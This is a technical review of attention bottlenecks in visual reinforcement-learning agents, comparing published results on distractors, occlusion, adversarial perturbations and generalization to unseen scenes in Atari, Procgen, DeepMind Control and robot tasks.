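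where D measures how different two sets of features are. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.4, the loss is 0.4, and training adjusts the gaze. If a new gaze position changes them to 0.1 and 0.7, the loss is zero. Because the scenes look alike overall, the gaze can reduce the loss only by emphasising the details that distinguish them. Randomly placed clutter should rarely help, since its position has no consistent relation to the return. The loss adjusts only the gaze and leaves the convolutional features alone.

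Lee and colleagues compared this agent with the same PPO learner without a gaze, over three training runs per task. In a task where the robot pokes a cube with a peg, the baseline needed 2.52 times as many steps as the full method to reach a 50% success rate. In PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the gaze alone was 1.17 times as efficient as the baseline and the full method 1.87 times. The extra calculations slowed each step, but the full method still reached 50% success in 20% less time. In a third task, standing a peg upright, only the full method passed 50%. The gains were small on simple tasks such as pushing a cube.

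After these tests in uncluttered scenes, the researchers added randomly placed objects similar in shape and colour to the relevant ones. In the cluttered version of PushT, the full method learned the task, but the gaze without the second objective failed to solve it and did worse than no gaze. One possible reason is that a single narrow gaze does more harm when it settles on a lookalike, because the features of the real object then fade. The full method was also the fastest to reach 50% in the cluttered cube-poking task.

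The clutter was present in both training and testing, so this wasn't a zero-shot test. The result shows that an agent can learn from differences in return to ignore lookalikes it meets repeatedly, but not that it would ignore new ones. The equivalent for AttentionAgent would be training on tracks with fake lanes. The method also needs returns that vary, because there is little to contrast if nearly every attempt earns the same reward. Lee and colleagues point out that a single gaze doesn't suit tasks that require watching several places at once. A single gaze could also fade out a relevant new object that appears far from its centre, unless the object drew the gaze towards it.

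### Clutter that robots haven't seen before

Some recent robotics experiments introduce distractors only after training and compare policies with and without attention. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations instead of maximising reward, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

*Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) trained a policy for a real robot with and without a module that learns which image features to combine, using 60 demonstrations with no distractors in view. The researchers then placed up to seven everyday objects, chosen from a set of 20, at random in the scene. In a task that required careful contact, the policy without the module failed every trial with distractors. Its attention spread over every recognisable object, whereas the policy with the module attended mostly to relevant regions.

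*Attention-DP3* (2026) adds attention to an existing robot policy that works from 3D data. In a simulated task of pushing with a stick, the researchers scattered zero to five unfamiliar blocks across the workspace. The version with attention outperformed the original at almost every level of clutter, with the largest gains at three to five blocks. Varying the number of blocks is more informative than a single test because it shows how the benefit changes as the scene gets harder.

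How a policy learns its attention also matters. In *Stereo Multistage Spatial Attention for Real-Time Mobile Manipulation Under Visual Scale Variation* (2026), a robot's attention points stayed on the target object in 30 trials with unseen or moving objects nearby. But when the researchers trained the same kind of attention as part of a different policy, ACT, it didn't learn stable points. They suspect that training ACT on single time steps gave it too little information about how the scene changes over time.

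In all of these robot tests, a policy does better by ignoring what is new. A policy that had learned to disregard everything except its target would do well, but it might also disregard a person's hand reaching across the table.

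## How sensitive are they to occlusion and adversarial perturbation?

A policy can cope with unfamiliar objects by ignoring them as long as its target stays in view, but an object in front of the target removes information the policy needs. An adversarial perturbation instead changes many pixels slightly, in a pattern computed to make the agent choose a different action. In both cases, a bottleneck could help by letting the agent act on the parts of the image that are still reliable. It could also hurt by making the agent depend on a few places that an obstacle can cover or an attacker can alter.

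### Pong with missing patches

*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* describes a 2021 experiment in which agents played Atari Pong with part of the screen missing. The agents used AttentionNeuron, the layer that made AttentionAgent more tolerant of new backgrounds in CarRacing. For Pong, the layer used 196 patches and 400 queries and passed its output to a convolutional policy as a 20 by 20 grid.

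The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of a PPO agent and trained these agents to reproduce its outputs. With no patches missing, the imitating agents consistently reached the maximum score of 21, even on a shuffled screen.

To simulate occlusion, the researchers removed a share of the patches at random during training, then tested each agent with various shares missing. The same positions stayed missing throughout a test episode, and the researchers ran 100 episodes for each combination of training share and test share. The agents' scores fell as more of the test screen went missing. The agent trained with 80% of the patches missing rarely beat the game's built-in opponent when tested with 80% missing, but it did fairly well with the full screen, which it had never seen in training.

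An agent can use a varying number of patches because AttentionNeuron applies the same key and value calculations to each one. The output size depends on the number of queries, so the policy gets a 20 by 20 grid whether AttentionNeuron receives 39 patches or 196. If the missing patches would have held a share r of a query's weight, the softmax multiplies the remaining weights by 1/(1 − r) so that they still sum to 1. With r = 0.2, a patch's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5. An ordinary convolutional network can't leave out a patch because it needs a value for every pixel. Something has to fill the gap, and the filters respond even to a black square.

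The training method may also explain why the full screen helped. The new agent learned to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the PPO agent's. When patches are missing, it does this best by predicting the PPO agent's average output over all the situations that fit the visible patches. If the ball is hidden, that average favours no particular move. Extra patches rule out some of the situations and bring the prediction closer to what the PPO agent would do.

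Real occlusion would be harder to handle. The researchers deleted the missing patches, whereas dirt on a camera lens would leave dirty patches that compete for attention with everything else. A robot would have to recognise and discard these patches to get the same benefit. The missing positions also stayed fixed, while a moving obstacle would keep changing them. In a separate test, the Pong agent's score fell from 21 to −2 when the researchers reshuffled the patches every 200 steps, and to −20 when they reshuffled them every 50. This suggests that changes during an episode can be much more disruptive than a fixed arrangement, although reshuffling isn't the same as occlusion.

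The experiment also had no convolutional baseline. A convolutional agent trained with random black squares on the screen might have learned to cope with them too, so the results don't show that attention makes an agent better at handling occlusion.

### When something covers a selected patch

AttentionAgent always selects ten patches, so its controller gets no signal when a relevant patch drops out of the selection. If mud covers a turn marker, the marker's patch loses votes and the eleventh-ranked patch may replace it, giving the controller the coordinates of something else.

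Occlusion does less harm when the selected patches duplicate each other. Suppose an obstacle has a 10% chance of covering each of ten patches, independently of the others. An agent that needs every patch would have trouble whenever at least one is covered, which would happen in 65% of frames (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An agent that could steer by any one of them would have trouble only when all ten are covered, which would happen in one frame in ten billion. An agent that selects a single region, like the one built by Pinto and Tavares, would have trouble in 10% of frames.

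An obstacle tends to cover neighbouring patches together. AttentionAgent's patches also overlap, so if they cluster around one turn, a single obstacle could hide most of them. Tang and colleagues' 2020 tests didn't measure how the agent responds to this kind of occlusion, because they chose side bars and a red blob that hid nothing it needed.

The query-based attention agent's weights also have to sum to 1. In the earlier example with 540 locations, the enemy had a logit of 6 and a weight of 0.43. If an obstacle reduced that logit to 0, every location would get a weight of about 0.002, and the answer would contain almost nothing about the enemy. The agent's memory might help it keep track of where the enemy had been, but Mott and colleagues didn't test this.

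No published study seems to compare a game-playing agent that has an attention bottleneck with an unconstrained convolutional agent under occlusion. The closest evidence comes from *Modularity through Attention* (2022), which describes a robot policy trained on demonstrations to follow instructions such as "Pick up the green bottle!" When up to 20% of the image was covered, its success rate fell by 1.1%, compared with 9.35% for BC-Z, an established imitation-learning policy. When 40% or more was covered, the two policies did not differ significantly.

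Much of the smaller drop under occlusion may come from staged training rather than attention. The researchers also trained the policy in stages, first to find the object and the robot's hand, then to move. In tests without occlusion, removing this staged training cut the average success rate from 82.4% to 36.4%, while removing only the training signal for where to attend cut it to 79.9%.

### Why small perturbations add up

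*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, explains that policies are sensitive to adversarial perturbations because they are built from the same kind of neural network as image classifiers. A simplified calculation shows how small changes can add up. Suppose an agent's preference for an action is a weighted sum of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 image, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and weights of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.05 can make every change push the sum in the same direction, moving it by 7,056 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 3.5.

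Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically move the sum by only √7,056 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.04, which is 84 times less. An agent that tolerates random noise may therefore fail under attack.

By the same calculation, if a bottleneck blocked 90% of the pixels, the attacker could move the sum by only 0.35. This assumes that the attack doesn't change which pixels the bottleneck blocks.

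### An attention module under attack

*BARReL* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) tested attention as a defence against adversarial perturbation in Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders. It added a bottleneck attention module, an existing add-on for convolutional networks, after the first layer of a standard Atari network. The module learns which locations and filter outputs to emphasise. Like Sparse FLS, it weights the features but keeps them in their grid. It adds only about 2,000 weights to a network of 2.25 million, so network size is unlikely to explain any difference.

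They used PPO to train agents with and without the module. They also made an adversarially trained version of each, attacking only every tenth frame because attacking too often can stop an agent from learning. In the tests, an attacker with access to the network's weights could change every pixel of every frame by up to 0.05. The table gives average scores over ten episodes, without and then with the attack.

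| Agent | Breakout | Ms. Pacman | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 166.2 → 0.4 | 1,736 → 504 | 700.5 → 29.5 |
| With module | 59.0 → 0.5 | 2,147 → 70 | 815 → 33 |
| Plain, adversarial training | 98.4 → 0.2 | 1,802 → 297 | 737 → 166.5 |
| Module, adversarial training | 96.8 → 1.5 | 1,826 → 253 | 734.5 → 42 |
| Module, adversarial training, recovery step | 6.3 under attack | 687 under attack | 170 under attack |

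Without an attack, adding the module lowered the Breakout score from 166 to 59, although Bykovets and colleagues write that it didn't reduce performance. The module raised the scores in the other two games. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The module alone did not consistently protect agents from attack. In Ms. Pacman, the agent with the module scored 70, compared with 504 for the plain network. It got the same score in all ten episodes, so the attack may have made it repeat one fixed sequence of moves.

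The module helped more with an extra recovery step. The network computes features and an attention map from the attacked frame, multiplies the features by the map, and passes the result through the module again and then the rest of the network, so the attention is applied twice. If the map gives the ball a weight of 0.9 and the background 0.1 both times, the final weights are 0.81 and 0.01, and the ball's weight rises from 9 times the background's to 81 times. Bykovets and colleagues found that the maps in these games had a very high contrast between important and unimportant areas, which suits this method.

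The recovery step raised the agent's score under attack in every game, from 1.5 to 6.3 in Breakout, from 253 to 687 in Ms. Pacman and from 42 to 170 in Space Invaders. The improved scores are still only 7%, 38% and 23% of what the agent earned without an attack. The gain is also smaller when measured against the best agent without the recovery step. In Space Invaders, the plain network with adversarial training scored 166.5, almost the same as the agent with the recovery step. In Ms. Pacman, the lead of 183 points over the plain network is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with only ten episodes.

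### Did the recovery step restore the right actions?

Bykovets and colleagues also checked individual decisions. Adversarial pixel changes of up to 0.05 altered the agent's preferred action in 93% of cases in Breakout and in all cases in Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders. The recovery step restored the original action 36% of the time in Breakout, 22% in Ms. Pacman and 3% in Space Invaders. Choosing at random among Breakout's four actions would match the original 25% of the time.

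In Space Invaders, the score quadrupled even though the agent almost never recovered its original action. The recovery step may have helped by disrupting the attack. 36% of the time, it produced a different action from the one the attack had caused, and even a poor action may be better than the attacker's choice. Multiplying the features by a random map would test this. If the score rose just as much, the gain would be due to the disruption rather than to attending to the right places.

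Bykovets and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery step depended on adversarial training, since agents trained without it generally learned maps unsuitable for recovery. They also note that the attacker didn't know about the recovery step, and they recommend testing against one with full knowledge of the defence.

### Attacks on the selection step

An attention map can't reliably remove a perturbation that changes the map. Giving perturbed features a low weight lets less of the perturbation through, but shifts in attention can still alter the result, even where the features don't change. If an attack lowers the ball's weight from 0.9 to 0.1, applying the map a second time lowers it to 0.01, so the recovery step strengthens the attack. Bykovets and colleagues note that their attacks were clearly visible in both the attention maps and the features.

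AttentionAgent is vulnerable in a different way, because an attacker only needs to change the ranking enough to replace one patch with another. The coordinates that the controller receives would then jump, and the jump could be large even if the pixel changes were tiny.

Standard attacks might fail to reveal this weakness because they follow gradients, and AttentionAgent's choice of ten patches has no useful gradient. An agent could then seem robust only because the attack had no useful gradient to follow. No one seems to have published an adversarial test of AttentionAgent or the query-based attention agent on its games, and a convincing test would need to include a gradient-free search.

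### Evidence from image classifiers

The query-based design has been tested more thoroughly as an image classifier. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) adapted it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their model queries the same photograph over several rounds before it names the object. They compared it with ResNet-152, a standard convolutional classifier, and used adversarial training for both.

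In the main test, an attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range and tried to make the model give a randomly chosen wrong label. After 1,000 attack steps, ResNet-152 still classified 29.5% of the images correctly. The attention model classified 34.0% correctly with two rounds of queries, 38.0% with four and 38.7% with sixteen. Without an attack, all four models scored between 70% and 73%. With stronger adversarial training, ResNet-152 reached 36.2% under attack and the sixteen-round model reached 46.1%.

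This is better evidence than the BARReL scores because attention helped consistently across attacks of different lengths. Zoran and colleagues also ran an attack that doesn't need gradients. It did less damage than the gradient-based one, which suggests that the model's robustness wasn't just a result of hidden gradients. But the attention model also used a larger feature grid (28 by 28 locations instead of the usual 7 by 7), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

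The protection was also limited. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy fell to 9.8% for the attention model and 6.3% for ResNet-152. In one example, the attack altered branches in the background to look slightly like a bloodhound and drew some of the model's attention to them, away from the main object.

A classifier also has an easier task than an agent because it gives only one answer per photograph. An agent's wrong action affects what it sees next, and an attacker can disturb the agent's memory at every step.

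### Stronger tests of defences

Some training methods protect Atari agents without using attention. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) describes one, RADIAL, which kept rewards high in four games when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255. That is about one-thirteenth of the limit in the BARReL tests, and the games were different, so the results don't show which defence is better. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) confirms that such agents are much harder to attack than ordinary ones, but notes that they were trained on simplified versions of the games.

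More recent work shows that how robust a defence appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that some earlier robust training methods failed against stronger attacks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested controllers for simulated vehicles that incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. Under random perturbations in one task, controllers with adversarial training had costs of 0.1 to 15, compared with 48 for an ordinary controller. Under the paper's own attack, the adversarially trained controllers' costs rose to between 65 and 72. None of these controllers used an attention bottleneck, but weak attacks could also make an attention agent look more robust than it is.

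A recurring problem in these tests is that the attacker does not know about the defence. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025), as in BARReL, the attack targets the undefended policy and the defence then cleans up the image. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) uses a more rigorous test for its defence, which moves a camera to get better views of a scene. The attackers know how the defence works, and they separately attack the recognition system and the part that decides where to move. An equivalent test for an attention agent would attack the selection step as well as the final action.

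Experiments on robots suggest that attention can help both attackers and defenders. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that adversarial patches did more harm in places the robot's policy attended to than in random places. *RECLAIM* (2026) defends against a patch by locating it from the attention it attracts, then cleaning up that part of the image. The method discounts attention that the robot's own position and movement can explain. With this correction, it covered 79% of the patch area, compared with 69% without it, and the robot succeeded in 65% of trials in one group of tasks, compared with 53%. Across all tasks, however, the success rate differed by only 2.5 percentage points. A patch that changed the robot's actions without attracting attention would also be harder for this method to find.

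## Can attention be trained to ignore irrelevant input in new scenes?

An attention bottleneck can protect an agent in a new scene only if it still selects relevant input there, and training reward doesn't determine whether it will. Suppose one version of AttentionAgent selects patches that are grey like the road, and another selects patches that aren't green like the grass. On the ordinary CarRacing track, both would select the same patches and earn the same reward, so training couldn't favour either. If the grass turned blue, the second would start selecting it.

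Researchers have tried to close this gap by limiting what the selection step can depend on, by giving it a training objective besides reward, and by altering the training images. But an extra objective or altered images might make an agent more robust even without a bottleneck, so a fair comparison is with an agent that has no bottleneck but is trained the same way.

### A mask on every pair of locations

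Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues point out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (February 2026) that a method for removing irrelevant information helps in new scenes only if the removal still works there. Their method limits what the removal can depend on.

Their agent uses self-attention to combine information across image locations before passing it to the policy. A convolutional network first describes each location by a list of features and adds numbers that encode its position. Each attention layer then computes, for every location, a weighted sum of the features of all locations. Ordinary self-attention gives every pair of locations a weight above zero, so it has the same leakage problem as other soft attention.

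Horsch and colleagues add a mask value Mᵢⱼ for each pair of locations, which is 1 if location i may receive information from location j and 0 if it may not. The agent draws this value at random, with

P(Mᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ + β).

Here q′ᵢ and k′ⱼ are a second set of queries and keys that serve only the mask, β sets how many links are open at the start of training, and σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The mask then enters the softmax:

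Aᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ Mᵢₖ exp(eᵢₖ).

When the mask closes a link, that link's weight is exactly zero, and the open links share the total. In the earlier example with 540 locations, a distractor with a logit of 7 took 54% of the weight, but it would take none if the mask closed its link, however high its logit. The researchers train the mask with the Gumbel-softmax trick, a standard approximation for random choices.

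Closing one link doesn't necessarily keep a location's content from the policy, because the content can take a detour. If location 5 passes information to location 9 in one layer, and location 9 passes it to the output in the next, the policy can still use location 5. Horsch and colleagues therefore count all the open routes from the image to the output. They get this count by multiplying the mask tables of successive layers, after adding 1 for the route by which each location keeps its own features. Training then includes the penalty

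loss = (α − open routes / possible routes)²,

with α set to 0.05 in the main experiments. If 20% of the routes are open, the penalty is 0.0225. If 5% are open, it is zero. The penalty rises again below 5%, which discourages the agent from closing everything.

A target of 5% of routes can leave far more than 5% of individual links open. A three-link route is open only if all three links are, so if each link were open 37% of the time, independently of the others, about 5% of these routes would be open.

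The method should generalize better because, in the first layer, each mask value Mᵢⱼ depends only on the features of locations i and j, so a new object elsewhere can't change it. Horsch and colleagues contrast this with an input mask, which multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1 before the agent processes the image. The network that produces an input mask can use the whole image, so a change anywhere might alter the mask everywhere.

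This argument applies only to the links between unchanged locations. The links to the new object depend on features the network may never have seen, so it may not close them. The contrast with input masks also depends on how the mask is computed. The mask in the comparison comes from a convolutional network, and if such a network has only a few layers, each mask value also depends on a limited neighbourhood.

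### Scores on training levels and unseen levels

Horsch and colleagues tested four agents on 10 of the 16 Procgen games. Each agent trained on the usual 200 levels for 25 million steps and then played 100 unseen ones. The researchers trained each agent ten times per game, using the same PPO settings and convolutional feature extractor for all four. The table gives average returns on unseen levels, with returns on training levels in brackets.

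| Game | Unconstrained | Plain attention | Attention with input mask | Sparse masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.4 (9.7) | 11.3 (14.4) | 12.0 (15.8) | 21.6 (26.5) |
| Chaser | 6.1 (7.8) | 2.7 (3.2) | 2.3 (2.3) | 8.7 (9.3) |
| Climber | 5.0 (8.4) | 5.7 (7.7) | 5.5 (7.7) | 6.8 (9.2) |
| CoinRun | 8.9 (9.8) | 8.4 (9.7) | 8.2 (9.3) | 8.8 (9.5) |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 (6.9) | 3.9 (5.3) | 4.9 (6.8) | 11.0 (13.2) |
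| FruitBot | 27.7 (31.2) | 30.1 (31.5) | 29.6 (31.5) | 30.7 (32.5) |
| Heist | 2.0 (7.4) | 2.6 (6.5) | 2.7 (5.5) | 4.1 (8.4) |
| Leaper | 3.7 (4.1) | 8.9 (9.7) | 8.4 (9.0) | 9.1 (9.8) |
| Maze | 4.7 (9.3) | 4.9 (5.8) | 4.5 (6.3) | 5.4 (9.8) |
| StarPilot | 42.6 (44.7) | 36.7 (37.3) | 38.4 (38.2) | 46.4 (48.6) |

The sparse agent scored highest on unseen levels in every game except CoinRun, where the unconstrained agent was slightly ahead. With ten runs per agent, these results are much stronger evidence than the 2020 tests of AttentionAgent.

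But most of the sparse agent's lead over plain attention comes from learning the training levels better. In Dodgeball, for example, it scored 13.2 on training levels, compared with 5.3 for plain attention. Averaged over the ten games, all three attention agents kept about 81% of their training score on unseen levels. If the mask mainly helped the agent cope with new levels, the sparse agent should have kept a larger share than the other two.

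Percentages can make a weak agent look better than it is, so the comparison is fairer in Leaper and CoinRun, the two games where the agents had similar training scores. In Leaper, the sparse agent scored 9.75 on training levels and 9.11 on unseen ones, while plain attention scored 9.74 and 8.88. In CoinRun, the sparse agent scored slightly lower in training (9.51 against 9.68) but higher on unseen levels (8.84 against 8.42). Both leads on unseen levels are about twice their standard error. The mask therefore seems to improve generalization itself, but by much less than the results in Dodgeball or BigFish suggest.

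The attention layers may matter more for generalization than the mask does. On unseen levels, the unconstrained agent kept only 64% of its training score on average. In Heist and Dodgeball, the agent with plain self-attention scored lower than the unconstrained agent on training levels but higher on unseen ones, so its advantage there can't come from learning the training levels better. But plain self-attention discards nothing outright, so the benefit may come from how it relates locations to each other rather than from restricting what the policy can use.

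The input mask did worse than plain attention on unseen levels in six of the ten games. None of the ten differences exceeds twice its standard error, so the scores show that the input mask did not reliably help, but not that it did harm. Horsch and colleagues also compared attention maps from Dodgeball. On a training level, the agent with the input mask attended mostly to the area around itself. On an unseen level, it also attended to places with no apparent meaning, while the sparse agent still concentrated on the area it was facing. An input mask can evidently fail to generalize, although a few example maps don't show how often it does.

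The benefit of sparsity depended on the game. In Dodgeball, where the agent mainly has to react to nearby threats, every degree of sparsity tested improved the score on unseen levels. Sparsity helped much less in Maze, which makes sense because choosing a route requires looking at most of the maze.

Horsch and colleagues didn't compare their learned mask with one that closes the same number of links at random. That comparison would be useful because the learned mask is also partly random during training, so the open links keep changing. This variation could discourage the agent from relying on any single detail, whether or not the mask closes the right links.

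### Attention trained by predicting actions

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, August 2026) tested whether this kind of randomness matters by modifying DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences the model generates. DreamerV3's world model learns partly by reconstructing whole images, so, like the one in the 2020 tests, it tends to keep irrelevant details.

TaskSense divides a 64 by 64 pixel image into an 8 by 8 grid of cells. Before the agent processes a new frame, a small network uses the agent's memory to predict how likely each cell is to be relevant. The agent then draws a random mask value between 0 and 1 for each cell and multiplies the cell's pixels by it. With the paper's settings, a cell with a probability of 0.5 is equally likely to get any value in this range, so the mask dims cells by varying amounts instead of switching them on or off. After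 training, the agent uses the probabilities as mask values.

Unlike AttentionAgent's selection step, this one doesn't read the current frame, so a new object, whether relevant or a distractor, can't affect the mask until the next time step. The queries of the query-based attention agent have the same delay.

The mask also limits the policy less than it appears to, because the agent's encoder receives the mask values along with the dimmed image. These values are included so that the encoder can tell a dark pixel from a dimmed one, but in principle it could also use them to undo the dimming.

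Two extra objectives train the mask. The first penalises the average probability over the 64 cells, which on its own would favour dimming everything. The second, inverse dynamics, trains a small network to predict the agent's action from the change between consecutive frames. This favours keeping the legs visible, because the action can be inferred from their movement but not from a random background. The world model reconstructs the masked image instead of the original.

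Islam and Huber trained TaskSense and DreamerV3 five times each on six DeepMind Control tasks, for 500,000 steps per run. In the distracting version, a randomly chosen video frame replaced the background at every step.

| Task | TaskSense, clean | DreamerV3, clean | TaskSense, distracting | DreamerV3, distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah Run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
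| Hopper Hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker Walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker Run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Average | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

TaskSense beat DreamerV3 on all six distracting tasks, but by a substantial margin on only three. In Hopper Hop and Cartpole Swingup, both agents failed to cope with the distractors, and in Walker Stand neither had much trouble with them. On the clean tasks, TaskSense scored 35% less than DreamerV3 in Walker Run and 15% less in Cheetah Run, although Islam and Huber write that it matches DreamerV3 on nearly all of them. The mask may well remove something useful. TaskSense also did better in Walker Run with distractors than without, which suggests that its scores vary considerably between runs.

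The ablations cover the distracting versions of Walker Walk and Cheetah Run. Without action prediction, the agent's return dropped substantially, and its attention in Cheetah Run became diffuse, whereas the full agent concentrated on the cheetah's legs. Replacing the random mask with a fixed calculation significantly reduced performance on both tasks, even though the agent could still attend to the same places. Islam and Huber suggest that random masks help by showing the agent many partial versions of each scene, which would make them a form of data augmentation. Reconstructing the full image instead of the masked one reduced performance less.

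The experiment shows that this mask needs the extra action-prediction objective. No variant kept that objective and removed the mask, so it is unclear whether DreamerV3 would have gained as much from action prediction alone.

Like the experiments with Gaze on the Prize, this doesn't seem to have been a zero-shot test. Islam and Huber don't describe a separate test with new scenes, so the agents had probably trained with the same kind of distractors they were tested on.

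### Keeping image reconstruction away from attention

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, September 2026) describes a second modification of DreamerV3 and provides the missing comparison, at least in a simple environment. Four learned queries, which are the same for every frame, each use a softmax to spread attention over an 8 by 8 grid of image features. The part of the world model that predicts the future receives only the four weighted sums, each with the average coordinates of the attended area. A second stream stores the rest of the image so that the model can still reconstruct the image during training, but the agent discards this stream when it imagines future events.

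Zhang and colleagues let only two objectives change the attention. One is action prediction, as in TaskSense. The other is a contrastive objective, which trains the attended features to be more alike in consecutive frames than in randomly paired ones. The researchers block the gradients from image reconstruction and the world model's predictions. Reconstruction error adds up over pixels, so a background that covers most of the image would otherwise dominate what the attention learns.

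StarWM was tested on clean scenes and on scenes with video backgrounds, whose frames played either in sequence or in random order. Each agent was trained three times per task, for 3 million steps with sequential video and 1 million steps in the other two conditions. The StarWM-R variant also trains its attention to predict reward. The table gives averages calculated from the individual scores on six DeepMind Control tasks.

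| Agent | Clean | Sequential video | Random frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 165 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | – | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 794 | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM-R | – | 538 | 542 |

StarWM scored 4% lower than DreamerV3 in clean scenes but roughly two to three times as high with distractors. R2-Dreamer, a world model that doesn't reconstruct images and lacks StarWM's attention, did best when the background was sequential video, but lost its advantage when the background was random frames. Testing with only one kind of background would have given a misleading ranking.

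These tests aren't zero-shot either. The agents trained with the videos in view, and all of them used the same pool of 100 clips.

The ablation that separates the effect of attention from that of the extra objectives uses NoisyShape, an environment that shows a geometric shape in front of random video frames. The agent's actions change the shape's colour, size and form, and there is no useful reward to learn from. Each world model predicted 15 steps ahead without seeing any more images, and the researchers then trained a small classifier to identify the current shape from the model's internal state. Random guessing among the four shapes would be right 25% of the time.

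- DreamerV3 reached 29%.
- DreamerV3 with the two extra objectives, but without attention, reached 27%.
- DreamerV3 with attention, but without the objectives or the second stream, reached 56%.
- StarWM reached 99.6%.

Attention improved this measure even without the extra objectives, which had no benefit unless attention was also used. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that the bottleneck helps beyond the effect of the training signal. However, the measure tracks what information a world model retains, not how much reward an agent earns.

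On the control tasks, attention helped only with the right training, and a badly trained bottleneck could do worse than none. In the ablation experiment, StarWM scored 873 in Walker Walk with random frames. Its score fell to 181 when gradients from reconstruction and from the world model could also change the attention, and to 135 when only the world model's gradients trained it. DreamerV3, which has no attention, scored 517 in the same condition. In Cheetah Run, StarWM scored 466, the two variants scored 181.75 and 199 respectively, and DreamerV3 scored 213.

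The attention weights help explain the drop. In Cheetah Run with random frames, one of StarWM's queries put 94% of its weight on a single cell on average. When the other gradients could reach the attention, the largest weight was 2%, close to the 1.6% each cell would get if the weight were spread evenly over all 64, so the attention was no longer selecting anything. The variant trained only by the world model's gradients scored 881 in clean Cheetah Run, well above StarWM's 752, so success in a clean scene did not indicate that its attention would work with distractors.

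The best bottleneck width, set by the number of queries, depended on the task. In Walker Walk with sequential video, StarWM scored 170 with one query, 929 with two, 902 with four and 585 with eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one query can't attend to several parts of a moving body at once. In Cartpole Swingup, the score continued to rise with more queries, from 192 with one to 395 with eight.

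### What action prediction leaves out

Predicting actions directs attention to things the agent controls, but some relevant things move without its direct control. In Ball-in-Cup, the agent swings a cup to catch a ball on a string. StarWM scored 948 in the clean version but only 98 with random frames, because the agent's latest action is hard to infer from the ball's movement. StarWM-R raised this score to 303, which is still less than a third of the clean score.

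The contrastive objective favours content that stays the same during an episode and differs between episodes, so it can retain some objects that the agent doesn't control. One example is the fixed target that an arm has to touch in Reacher, where StarWM scored 690 with random video frames in the background. The objective also favours a background video that plays in order, because neighbouring frames look alike. With sequential video, the background competed with the target for attention, and StarWM's score fell to 391. StarWM-R scored 657 with random frames and 789 with sequential video.

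The same competition may explain a failure in Cartpole Swingup with sequential video. StarWM attended to the ends of the track instead of the cart and scored 308. With reward prediction, it attended to the cart and pole and scored 771.

Zhang and colleagues argue that no objective based on observation alone can fully solve this problem. A predictable object that the agent doesn't control could be scenery or the goal, and the agent can't determine which from images alone. Reward can distinguish the two, as differences in return did in Gaze on the Prize. But reward from the training environment only identifies what mattered there, so the agent can't use it to determine whether an object it meets for the first time is relevant.

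### Does attention add anything to data augmentation?

Data augmentation alters the training images so that an agent learns to behave the same way despite the changes. It directly addresses the problem of the grey road and green grass, because an agent that has seen grass in many colours can't succeed by selecting whatever isn't green. It also doesn't require a bottleneck.

Two older methods combine augmentation with a mask. *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Lian and Yu, 2021) trains a separate network to find the moving foreground in each image and passes only that to the policy. In Walker Walk with a video background, the agent scored 870, compared with 616 for the base learner, soft actor-critic (SAC).

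*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine et al., 2022) used saliency maps during training to make SAC's value estimates depend mainly on the most influential pixels. With the hardest video backgrounds, the resulting agent averaged 748 over five tasks, compared with 125 for SAC.

Both studies trained agents in clean scenes and tested them with unfamiliar backgrounds, so, unlike the StarWM experiments, they are zero-shot tests. They also include agents that use augmentation without a mask, such as SODA, which trains its encoder to produce similar features for an image and an altered copy. Both SODA and the foreground method have versions that add photographs of real places to the augmentations. The table compares the four versions' average scores with video backgrounds over the five tasks for which Wang and colleagues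 report results for all four. SAC averaged 546 on the same tasks.

| Method | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SODA (no mask) | 583 | 810 |
| Foreground mask | 764 | 889 |

Without a mask, adding photographs to the augmentation raised the score by 227 points. The mask's advantage over SODA was 181 points without photographs and 79 with them. Attention and augmentation seem to have partly the same effect, so the mask adds less when the augmentation is stronger.

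The two methods differ in more than the mask, so the mask may not explain even the whole 79-point lead. Most of that lead comes from Finger Spin and Walker Walk, and SODA did slightly better in Ball-in-Cup. The comparison without photographs is less reliable because, in two of the tasks, Wang and colleagues also subtracted an average of past frames to remove slow-moving backgrounds.

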